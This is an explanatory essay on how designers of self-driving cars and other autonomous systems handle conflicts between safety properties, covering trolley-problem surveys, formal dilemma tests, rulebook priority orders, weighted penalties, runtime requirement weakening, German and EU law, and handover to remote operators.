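In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger, and 76% thought the sacrifice was more moral. The approval rate was 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Participants were much less willing to own a car that would sacrifice them.

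| Question (answers on a scale up to 100) | Median answer |
|---|---|
| What is the most moral programming, from protecting the passenger at all costs (0) to minimizing casualties (100)? | 85 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that protects its passengers? | 50 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a family member to minimize casualties? | 19 |
| How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if the government does not require it to minimize casualties? | 59 |
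| How likely are you to buy one if the government does require it? | 21 |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person is tempted not to. Suppose a city of a million people has ten such emergencies a year, each involving one passenger and ten pedestrians, and everyone is equally likely to be among the victims. If all cars minimize casualties, 10 people die each year, compared with 100 if all cars protect their passengers. Everyone is safer when all cars minimize casualties, but if one person switches to a self-protective car, that person escapes the risk of being sacrificed and puts ten times that risk on other people.

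A law could remove the temptation, but participants mostly opposed one, and it might lead to more deaths by putting people off self-driving cars altogether. Suppose these cars would prevent 27,000 deaths a year once everybody used them, and a duty to minimize casualties would prevent another 100. If the duty delayed universal use by two days, the delay would lead to more deaths than the duty prevents in a year.

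The answers about buying are weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. Respondents were imagining a product that nobody sold, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that early attitudes to a public issue may not last. Ten years later, according to *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), nobody could yet buy a fully autonomous car, although Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. The company chooses the software in its taxis, so passengers' only choice is whether to take a different taxi.

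### Where the social dilemma enters

A moral dilemma is a clash between duties that cannot all be met. A single agent can face one at a single moment, even if everybody agrees about what matters. A social dilemma requires many people, none of whom has to face conflicting duties. For example, each buyer is free to choose either kind of car.

A conflict between verified properties has the structure of a moral dilemma. For example, a car that is too close to a stopped van must either hit the van or enter the cycle lane, whether or not any other self-driving cars exist.

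The social dilemma arises when somebody has to decide which property takes priority. If there is a cyclist in the cycle lane, the decision determines whether the cyclist or the people in the vehicles bear the risk. A buyer might want their own car to steer but every other car to brake. A solver can find the conflict but cannot determine whose preference should count. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to side with the buyer. *All things equal*, a study of how experts on autonomous vehicles reason about trolley problems, notes that Mercedes-Benz announced it would prioritize occupants over other road users.

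### The Moral Machine and later surveys

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through an online game. Each session showed 13 unavoidable accidents. In one, a car with failed brakes could either kill three elderly people crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. The game varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, and whether they were crossing legally.

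Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an elderly one. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mostly Latin American group. The players chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations.

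The preference for the young conflicts with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers have to follow public opinion on this, but they expect a strong backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

Few of these results would help an engineer rank safety properties. A property such as "never touch another vehicle" applies regardless of who is inside, and the designer ranks it in advance for a whole class of states, without knowing who the victims will be. The comparison between passengers and pedestrians is more useful, but the preference for sparing pedestrians was weak. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites a finding from another survey that is closer to what a designer needs. Participants in that survey preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an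 emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome.

*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) surveyed 460 people in China and also found a significant difference between how they wanted cars to be designed and what they would buy. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reported two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, that found a preference for leaving decisions in such dilemmas to human drivers rather than machines.

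The gap may shrink when harm is only a small risk. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right in 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely, and moving closer to one side made a collision on that side more likely. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

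On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by roughly two steps for each additional passenger. They did so even when they imagined themselves in the self-driving car, although moving it increased their own risk. In a follow-up study, 92% of participants knew that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the result. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be milder in everyday traffic than in scenes of certain death. However, their participants did not have to say which car they would buy, and that question produced the largest gap in the earlier surveys.

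### A formal test for dilemmas

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, needed a supply of moral dilemmas to train a language model to argue about ethics. They had another model extract 185 candidates from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translate each into a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. The solver Z3 then checked three conditions:

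- P and D₁ can hold together.
- P and D₂ can hold together.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold together.

Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed. The test is meant to exclude stories in which a compromise would satisfy both duties. In a separate batch of 130 synthetic dilemmas, 20 failed for that reason.

Two conflicting safety properties meet the same test if each can be satisfied on its own. P describes the state, and the three conditions mean that the two properties form a minimal unsatisfiable core. The car behind the van meets this test, as does the door that must be locked against unauthorized entry but unlocked in a fire. Hardly anyone would call the door a moral dilemma, because it should be unlocked if there is a fire.

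The test can also reject a genuine dilemma, because its result depends on how the designers divide up the duties. In the first scene that Bonnefon and colleagues used, every action kills somebody. If the designers write a single property, "never injure a person", no action satisfies it, so the case fails the test because one duty is impossible on its own. If they split it into "never injure a passenger" and "never injure a pedestrian", the same scene passes.

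De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Their encoding treats every duty as absolute, so it cannot represent one duty as outweighing another, and many dilemmas depend on how duties compare. For example, if the car behind the van brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it hits the van at about 25 kilometres an hour, which people wearing seat belts will usually survive. Steering into a cyclist could easily be fatal. Most people would probably find it easy to choose braking, even though both options put somebody at risk.

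*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) defines a moral dilemma more strictly, as a situation in which every available choice, including doing nothing, is in some way unethical. The conflicts in the earlier examples differ widely by this standard.

| Conflict | What is at stake | Moral dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with obstacles on all four sides | A bump | No |
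| Instructions to climb and descend over Überlingen | 71 lives, but either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision | No |
| Badly parked car beside a solid line, on an empty road | A delay, a tight gap or a crossed line | Hardly |
| Patient who switches to partial consent during outdoor tracking | The patient's privacy or medical monitoring | Arguably |
| Car too close to a stopped van, with a cyclist alongside | Injury to people in the vehicles or to the cyclist | Yes, though most people would agree on the answer |

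The deadliest conflict in the table is not a moral dilemma. The crews and the controller needed a rule about whose instruction took priority, and almost any rule would have worked if everyone had followed it.

### Choosing by default

The strongest reason for treating some conflicts as ethical is that the ranking of properties determines who is harmed. Engineers choose a ranking even if they never discuss it, because the controller always does something. Suppose the obstacle in the earlier braking example is a pedestrian. The car has to brake at 6.7 metres per second squared or more to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and at 4.6 or less to avoid being hit by the driver following closely behind. An engineer who wants to favour neither might program the safety filter to minimize the sum of the squared violations. The filter then brakes at about 5.6, halfway between the two limits. The car hits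 the pedestrian at about 28 kilometres an hour and the follower hits the car, whereas either ranking would have prevented one of the collisions.

Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, point out that programming moves such decisions from a driver under extreme stress to an engineer with time to think. People rarely blame a driver for a wrong split-second choice, but they may expect more of the engineer. Menon and Alexander also argue that a system that shifts risk from some people to others needs an explicit justification, even if it reduces the total risk. For example, a car that always hit the smaller pedestrian when a crash was unavoidable would need this justification even if it crashed less often than human drivers.

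Ordinary driving also shifts risk from some people to others. Krügel and Uhl describe a Google patent for a car that moves away from a truck on one side even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. This lowers the risk to people in the self-driving car but raises it for those in the small car. The self-driving car doesn't have to violate one safety property to satisfy another, and no collision is imminent, so a check for conflicts would find none.

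### The case against trolley problems

Many engineers think this framing is a mistake. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that the dilemmas are too contrived to be useful in practice and should not inform engineering or policy. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues agree that trolley problems focus on the wrong things. A car's perception and the results of its actions are both uncertain, and only a tiny fraction of the situations compatible with its sensor data have exactly two outcomes, both fatal.

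The participants also argue that a good driver avoids such situations. Learners are taught to slow down when they turn into a narrow street where something might suddenly block the way. Kuipers, a computer scientist, calls these moments "upstream decision points". The earlier calculations support this argument, since the car between an obstacle and a follower could have satisfied both properties by slowing down sooner.

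Koopman, a safety engineer, thinks that trolley problems have distracted people from more urgent questions, such as who decides when a car is safe enough to put on the road. His team found that a widely used vision system could fail to detect people in high-visibility clothing through long stretches of slightly noisy video. A fault like this endangers a road worker far more than any ranking of safety properties does.

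People usually answer the argument from rarity by saying that rare events will happen to somebody once there are millions of self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how rare dilemmas are, because drivers who die cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed them. They also say that the right answer does not depend on how often dilemmas occur. That is true, but frequency does affect how much effort the question deserves, and a team whose pedestrian detection is still faulty should probably fix that first.

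Uncertainty makes the ethical question harder to see but does not remove it. Krügel and Uhl compare a one-half chance that one person dies with a one-third chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67), while the second is less likely to kill anyone. Patents from Google and Waymo describe multiplying the size of each harm by its probability and adding the results, which favours the first option. This rule is defensible, but using it is still an ethical choice.

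Slowing down earlier also has limits, because it makes trips longer and removes only the conflicts that the car can predict. It cannot help if the brakes fail or a tree falls just in front of the car. There isn't always a safe default either. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little information the car will have. That may settle the case of the van and the cyclist, but it does not help the car between the pedestrian and the follower, where the question is how hard to brake.

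### What existing duties already settle

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford who worked on the problem with Ford, thinks the law has largely answered it. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he explains that drivers owe a duty of care to everyone on the road and must obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. If someone else breaches their duty, for example by running a red light, the car must do everything it physically can to avoid hitting them, but without drawing anyone else into the accident.

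If a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane, the car may therefore cross a double yellow line when the opposite lane is empty, but it may not swerve into oncoming traffic. Nobody has to compare the value of the cyclist's life with anyone else's. Gerdes thinks a car could not make such a comparison reliably, and that a manufacturer that programmed a car to try would probably face significant liability.

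This approach settles several of the earlier conflicts. The car behind the van has to stay out of an occupied cycle lane, because the cyclist has done nothing wrong. The car between a pedestrian and a following vehicle has to brake hard if the pedestrian is crossing legally, because the following vehicle created the conflict by driving too close.

Other cases remain open. If the pedestrian has stepped out illegally, both the pedestrian and the follower have breached their duties, so a rule that keeps the accident with whoever caused it does not settle which of them should bear it. The rule is also hard to apply when nobody is at fault. Gerdes mentions mechanical failures, falling trees and sinkholes as causes of collisions that would remain even if the car always met its duty of care, and the scene pictured in the Moral Machine begins with a brake failure. Under Gerdes's exception, the car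 would also have to wait behind the parked car beside a solid line, because passing it is not necessary to avoid a collision.

Gerdes concedes that a car without explicit rules for unavoidable collisions will still behave in some way, and that it is fair to ask how. The critics are probably right that dilemmas deserve a small share of a safety team's time. But when a check finds a conflict in a state the car can reach, and neither earlier action nor an existing duty resolves it, someone still has to decide what the car should do.

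### A smart home that would not evacuate

One way to choose is to ask the people affected to approve the system's ethical rules. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use an example from their own work to explain why they think approval is not enough.

A smart home can switch on the lights and tell people to leave. Its designers gave it the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a harm as the means to a good result. They gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use energy. Then they considered a fire at night. The house has four options:

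- If it does nothing, people stay in the burning house.
- If it only switches on the lights, nobody tells people to leave.
- If it only tells people to leave, they cannot see the way out.
- If it does both, everyone escapes, but the rule forbids this because the lights count as a harm and are the means of escape.

The house therefore evacuated no one. The designers had not noticed this consequence of the rule, and Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve the model would have missed it too. At first the developers could not agree on a correction. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the energy use as a side effect of the lights, so it is no longer part of the chain that leads to safety.

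Here an ethical rule created a conflict where there was no moral difficulty. The tools for finding conflicts in a single state would have exposed it if somebody had written down the requirement to evacuate people in a fire. Dennis and Fisher recommend this kind of check, in which designers pick situations with a clear right answer and verify that the system always gives it.

They also recommend verifying that the program applies its ethical theory correctly. In one study, a robot ranked its possible tasks by Asimov's laws, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and protecting the robot third. The researchers checked every combination of preferences among two or three tasks. Whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or second. This proves that the robot follows the ranking but doesn't establish whether the ranking is good.

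### Everyday value conflicts

Rakow and colleagues agree that classic dilemmas are rare in everyday traffic. They are more concerned with value conflicts, in which every option compromises something people care about, such as safety, fairness, comfort or punctuality. When one truck slowly overtakes another on a motorway, the driver of the slower truck can slow down to let the traffic behind them flow again. No law requires this, and it delays the delivery slightly. A self-driving truck will face such cases far more often than a choice between two deaths, and it needs some policy for them.

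In another example, a self-driving car overtakes cyclists at a legal distance but still frightens them, and it cannot detect their discomfort. Rakow and colleagues suggest that the designers could give the car a way to recognize discomfort, forbid close overtaking, or give less weight to saving time. They recommend simulating such encounters during development and showing the simulations to cyclists, who might point out problems that the designers had missed, such as noise or spray from a wet road.

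Most value conflicts are trade-offs between preferences, so a check of safety properties finds them only if a team has written the preferences as strict rules. For example, a rule to stay at least two metres from a cyclist when overtaking can conflict on a narrow road with a ban on crossing the centre line or a duty not to hold up traffic.

The proposal also includes a "value-aligned operational design domain", which specifies which goals a vehicle may sacrifice on its own and when it must hand over the decision. On a motorway, for example, a car might balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic itself, but leave the decision to the driver once it is 85% confident that the trip will take over 20% longer.

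Rakow and colleagues have not tested these ideas on a vehicle, and they leave open how often a car may disregard a value and still count as respecting it. One suggestion is to set a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. A program could easily check this, but a car could meet the quota on empty roads, where it loses little efficiency by doing so, and ignore the environment whenever the two goals seriously conflict.

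## Deciding which property gives way, and checking the decision

When a check finds a conflict in a state the car can reach, the designers can respond in four ways. They should usually try these in the order of this table, because the later responses leave more to be resolved while the car is driving.

| Response | Example for the car behind a badly parked car | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the conflict by design | Keep the car off streets where this can happen | The car is less useful |
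| Weaken a property | Require less clearance at low speed | Less protection |
| Rank the properties | Cross the solid line rather than wait | The car knowingly breaks a rule |
| Hand over to a person | Ask a remote operator | It takes time, and somebody has to be available |

### Removing the conflict

If the conflict cannot arise, no property has to give way. The car between an obstacle and a close follower could keep both its properties at 15 metres per second but not at 20, so driving slower would prevent that conflict. To avoid the conflict at the parked car, the lane would have to be 4.1 metres wide instead of 3.5. The designers could exclude narrower lanes with solid lines from the operational design domain, but that would probably rule out a great many streets.

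Planning further ahead can also help. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that overtakes a long truck shortly before a sign that restricts overtaking. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead detects the problem only when the car is beside the truck and can no longer finish overtaking before the sign. A planner that accounts for the sign earlier does not start to overtake.

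Sometimes the car cannot know what will happen, such as whether a driver in the next lane will cut in. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish two approaches. A reactive planner carries on as normal until it detects the cut-in, then switches to a fallback, such as stopping. A proactive planner makes a plan for each possibility and gives the plans the same first few seconds, so that the car can still follow either one afterward. Proactive planning takes more computation, and a car that prepares for everything may drive very cautiously.

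Rakow and colleagues add that some conflicts arise only because the car has wrong information about its surroundings. If it wrongly registers an oncoming vehicle, for example, it may rule out a safe way round an obstacle. Better sensors or information from other vehicles can resolve such conflicts without changing the properties.

### Weakening a property

A property may be stricter than its purpose requires. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses clearance rules that demand a fixed distance plus an amount proportional to speed. If a car has to leave 0.2 metres plus 0.08 metres for each metre per second, it needs one metre of clearance at 36 kilometres an hour but only 0.4 metres at 9. The car could then pass the parked car slowly within its lane and break neither rule, although it would have little room if somebody opened a door.

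Another way to weaken a property is to write an exception into it. Manas and colleagues describe a system in which the basic rule forbids crossing a solid line, but a further layer allows the car to cross with caution to get round a stalled vehicle. The British Highway Code has a similar exception for passing a stationary vehicle. With such an exception, a program monitoring the car can distinguish justified crossings from unjustified ones. But exceptions accumulate, and people easily misread them, as the dressing robot's 39 exceptions showed.

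Designers can also let the system weaken requirements itself at runtime. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) tried this on simulated drones with four safety and mission functions. For each function, the designers state the original requirement and the weakest version they would accept.

| Function | Original requirement | Weakest acceptable version |
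|---|---|---|
| Delivery planning | Fly fast enough to deliver a donor organ on time | The same |
| Safe landing | Land if the battery is below 40% | Land if it is below 20% |
| Avoiding a pursuing drone | Stay more than 10 metres away | Stay more than 2 metres away |
| Staying inside the boundary | When within 20 metres of the boundary, move back beyond 20 metres | Keep more than 2 metres away |

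(The paper gives the distances without units, but they are presumably metres.)

When two functions issue commands that affect the same thing, such as the drone's direction, an optimization program takes over. It uses a model of how the drone's position, speed and battery will change, and looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies both requirements while weakening them as little as possible in total. The drone then carries out those actions. If no acceptable weakening works, the drone follows one of the two functions.

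The researchers paired delivery with landing, and pursuit with the boundary. They generated 25 random scenarios for each pair and ran each scenario four times, twice with weakening and twice with a fixed priority for one function or the other. They scored each run by the margin by which the drone met or missed its original requirements. For example, a drone that must fly at 5 metres or higher but dips to 3 scores −2.

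Weakening gave a better average score across both requirements in both pairs. In the organ delivery scenarios, the average was negative for every method because a drone cannot land and fly on at the same time. Unlike fixed priority, weakening met the minimum requirement for landing even in its worst run, but it could not guarantee the minimum for delivery or for the boundary. Its worst score for the boundary was −22.26, compared with −46.26 for fixed priority. Weakening sometimes failed to meet the boundary minimum because the drone was already unable to avoid the boundary. The computation took 0.28 seconds on average, less than the half-second between the drone's control updates.

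These scores do not show that compromise is safer, because averaging over both requirements favours any method that compromises. Chu and colleagues themselves recommend a fixed priority for functions such as emergency braking, where even a small degradation is unacceptable. Because the method minimizes the sum of the weakenings, it also counts being a metre closer to the other drone the same as being a metre closer to the boundary. Designers who use it should choose that relative weighting deliberately.

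### Ranking the properties

If nobody can remove the conflict or accept a weaker property, the designers have to say which property the car should violate. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did this. A rule assigns each possible outcome a number for how badly that outcome violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority.

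The way a rule scores violations determines what the car does once it has to break the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores any violation as 1, a car that has to speed up briefly gains nothing by slowing down again. If the score is instead the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner lowers it. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes as much as possible.

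The simplest order is strict priority, also called lexicographic order. The car compares two outcomes by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ and ignores all lower-ranked rules. In the parked-car example, waiting breaks only the duty to make progress, passing within the lane breaks only the clearance rule (by 0.6 metres), and passing at the required distance breaks only the solid-line rule (also by 0.6 metres). The car therefore violates whichever of the three ranks lowest.

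| Order, highest first | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Clearance, solid line, progress | Waits |
| Clearance, progress, solid line | Crosses the line |
| Solid line, progress, clearance | Passes too close |

The top two rows differ only in whether "make progress" ranks above "do not cross the line". When it does, the car crosses the line instead of waiting.

Published examples show the same sensitivity. Censi and colleagues rank not being blocked above clearance and lane keeping, so their car never waits. It crosses the lane boundary if clearance ranks second, and passes with less clearance if lane keeping does. Xiao and colleagues rank the minimum speed last, and in one scenario their car stopped behind a parked vehicle. They thought this might be undesirable, so they also relaxed the lane-keeping rule and obtained a path round the vehicle. But stopping was the better outcome under their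 own order. Designers who disagree with a result like this should change the order, because otherwise a proof that the car follows it only shows that the car will behave in a way they do not want.

#### Leaving some priorities open

A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. Suppose progress ranks above clearance and the solid line, but nobody has ranked those two against each other. Waiting is then worse than passing, but neither way of passing is better than the other, so the engineers may choose either.

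This allows several countries to share a basic rulebook and add their own details. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every existing preference: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule ranked below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier decisions, so the designers have to check the whole set again. The company's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups.

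Splitting a rule can matter as much as ranking it. In one experiment, the planning software registered two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 13 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had slightly more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause. The car then stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

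#### Weighted sums

Designers can multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results instead of ranking the rules strictly. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each second of waiting, 100 points for each metre over the line, and 200 points for each metre of missing clearance. Crossing the line by 0.6 metres then adds 60 points, and passing 0.6 metres too close adds 120. The car waits if it predicts that the parked car will leave within a minute and otherwise crosses the line, which is probably what most drivers would do.

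With a weighted sum, enough of a small benefit can outweigh a serious harm. If the penalty is 100,000 points for a collision and one point for each second of delay, the car will accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision to save more than 100 seconds. Strict priority rules out such trades, but a car that ranks staying behind the solid line above making progress will wait all day to avoid crossing by a centimetre. A threshold can limit the wait. If progress ranks above the line but counts as violated only after a minute of waiting, the car waits for a minute and then crosses.

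Designers can also combine the two methods. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that a rulebook corresponds to a weighted sum when all its rules have equal rank, and to strict priority when the rules are completely ranked. A reasonable arrangement is to use strict priority between groups of rules, with human safety at the top, and weights within each group.

#### Finding the least bad course of action

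Once the order exists, a program has to find the course of action that violates it least. Xiao and colleagues' program first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and tries again, then the next group, then both, and so on upwards. With three groups there are eight combinations, and the number doubles with each further group. The program also penalizes the size of each violation, so it relaxes a rule no more than necessary.

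In one simulation, the car could not keep the required distance from both a parked vehicle and a moving one, because the required distance grows with speed. When the program relaxed the minimum-speed rule, the car slowed down, passed between them and satisfied all the other rules.

This procedure can relax a rule unnecessarily. It enforces the rules with control barrier functions, whose constraints can have no solution even when the vehicle could still stay safe, as in the example of the drone descending at full thrust. If the program finds no path, the rules may conflict, or the designers may have chosen poor gains.

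### Ties and strict rules

Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose in *Formal Raising* that developers include explicit, checkable ethical properties throughout an AI system's training and when it chooses its actions. Their small demonstration program could equally well rank a vehicle's actions. Designers give each property a priority and a test for whether an action violates it, and they can mark a property as strict. The program rejects any action that violates a strict property if another action does not. It then compares the remaining actions one priority level at a time, from the highest down, by how many properties each action violates at that level.

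In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while giving false information violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses the lie. It also records that the lie violates truthfulness, so a reviewer can see which property gave way. With this method, nobody has to write an exception that allows lying to save a life, or further exceptions to that one, but every such decision depends on a single ranking of the properties.

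If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports a tie instead of choosing arbitrarily. For example, if clearance has priority 80 and the solid line and progress both have 50, waiting and crossing tie. Drechsler and Plump suggest asking a person, adding a property, or deciding by a goal unrelated to ethics. A moving car cannot wait for an answer, so designers should search for ties before deployment and give the car a default for any they miss. They should do the same for cases where every action violates a strict property, because the car will still do something when the program reports that no action is admissible.

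Counting violations treats a car that crosses the line by a centimetre the same as one that crosses by a metre, whereas a rulebook's scores can distinguish them. The count also depends on how the designers divide up the properties. If they split "do not cross the line" into one property for the front wheels and one for the rear, crossing counts as two violations and waiting becomes the preferred action. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a single fixed order may be too rigid, and that a correct comparison still gives the wrong answer if the program has misjudged the consequences of an action.

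### Who sets the order

The surveys described earlier show that people disagree about whom a car should protect, and that buyers have an interest in the answer. Censi and colleagues think national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They would leave the other priorities to manufacturers. The lawyer Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, insists that law takes precedence over technology, so a car must respect every legal norm that applies to it, whatever its technical limits. On this view, a company may not rank a traffic law low just because its software has trouble obeying it.

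Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account, and the law explicitly gives human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, the system may not weigh them further by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The car may therefore damage property to save a person, but the law does not rank a pedestrian in front of the car against a driver behind it, or specify whether the system may consider how many people are at risk.

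The same law deals with cases like the parked car. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who can approve it remotely. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. In effect, the law ranks people's safety first, traffic law second and progress last, but lets the supervisor put progress above traffic law in a particular case.

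Other rules say less about conflicts:

- The EU's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles also forbid weighing lives by personal characteristics. They add that protecting people outside the vehicle must not rank below protecting those inside.
- The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. This matches the last of the five common-sense rules in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.
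- Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard, that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It counts a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, so it does not demand perfect compliance. It leaves the details to a statement of safety principles.

None of these gives an engineer a way to decide whether keeping clearance matters more than not crossing a solid line. In Britain, part of the answer may come from how the authorities treat violations. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) notes that the Highway Code contains legal rules but is not itself legally binding, and that some violations may be excusable. Its simulation therefore records separately whether a vehicle broke a rule and whether it deserves a penalty.

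The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving cars, notes that for an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above keeping to its side of the road. It also includes a method that learns an order from people's judgements of recorded drives, swapping groups of rules until the order matches those judgements as closely as possible. Designers who use such a method should keep human safety fixed at the top, as Censi and colleagues recommend for anything learned from data.

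*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling some priorities only during operation. Law and safety would set fixed limits, within which the system would negotiate among the people it affects. An environmental monitoring drone, for example, would always obey aviation rules but could adjust how much it disturbs wildlife or records nearby residents. This is a research agenda, not a tested method. It would also make verification harder, because engineers would have to check every order of priorities that the negotiation could produce.

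### Handing the decision to a person

A person can judge circumstances that nobody foresaw, but only if there is time. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car 12 metres behind a stopped van reaches it in less than a second. Zheng and colleagues also note that highly automated vehicles operate without a human fallback, so they need a safe response of their own. Handing the decision to a person therefore suits conflicts in which the car can safely wait at a standstill.

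The "value-aligned operational design domains" of Rakow and colleagues, introduced earlier, settle the handover in advance. Besides its ranking of goals, each domain has three kinds of conditions, each with a required level of confidence:

- Entry conditions must hold before the vehicle may use the domain. In the motorway example, the car must not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds.
- Invariants must hold throughout. The car must be on the motorway in normal traffic and not plan to leave within 30 seconds.
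- Exit conditions end the domain and name who takes over. If the car is 70% confident that it will have to leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it transfers control.

Like the buffers described earlier, the difference between 60 and 30 seconds stops the car from repeatedly entering and leaving the domain. A car due to leave in 45 seconds is allowed to stay in the domain but not to enter it, so the check must also confirm that another domain covers a car that joins the motorway for such a short trip.

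Before it asks a person for a decision, the vehicle has to calculate the latest moment at which an answer would still help, and prepare a manoeuvre in case none comes. It also has to explain the conflict to that person. In the parked-car example, the designers could let the vehicle wait for up to two minutes before asking a remote operator for permission to cross the line. If nobody answers, it keeps waiting. If a queue of traffic or an ambulance behind it makes waiting dangerous, a different domain with a different order of priority would have to apply.

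### Checking the ranked behaviour

A declared order is only useful if the car follows it. Let c(s) be the action that the controller takes in state s, and let a ≺ b mean that action a ranks strictly better than b. A solver can then search for a mistake:

∃s ∃a: a ≺ c(s)

Any answer consists of a state and an action that the controller should have preferred in that state. This query is easier than the search for conflicts because it contains no "for all" quantifier, so one solver can look for the state and the better action together. A similar check in the verification study of the robot that followed Asimov's laws went through every combination.

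If the solver proves there is no answer and the order is strict, the car violates a lower property only when a higher one requires it. If the car crossed the line when another available action would have respected it and done no worse on any higher property, that action would rank better, so the solver would have found it. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, because the car may violate a property just to reduce several lesser violations.

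For conflicts over time, the comparison has to cover whole courses of action, because the controller's earlier actions can cause a violation that is unavoidable by the time it happens, as when the car brakes too late for the stopped van. The engineers therefore also have to prove that the controller stays within the set of states from which it can satisfy all its properties, unless something outside its control forces it out.

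When such proofs are too difficult, engineers can test individual drives. Xiao and colleagues take a recorded or hand-drawn path and search for a better one under the declared order of priority. In one test, the original path came slightly too close to a pedestrian (a violation score of 0.01), left the lane (0.23) and came too close to a moving vehicle (0.22). The search found a path that broke only the lane-keeping rule (0.124) and the minimum-speed rule (0.111), so the original path failed the test.

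A failure is conclusive in the model, because anyone can inspect the better path, but a pass shows only that the search found nothing better. The test can also be too strict, since a path fails even if the alternative is only negligibly better. Xiao and colleagues suggest giving such paths a "provisional pass" and then examining them more closely.

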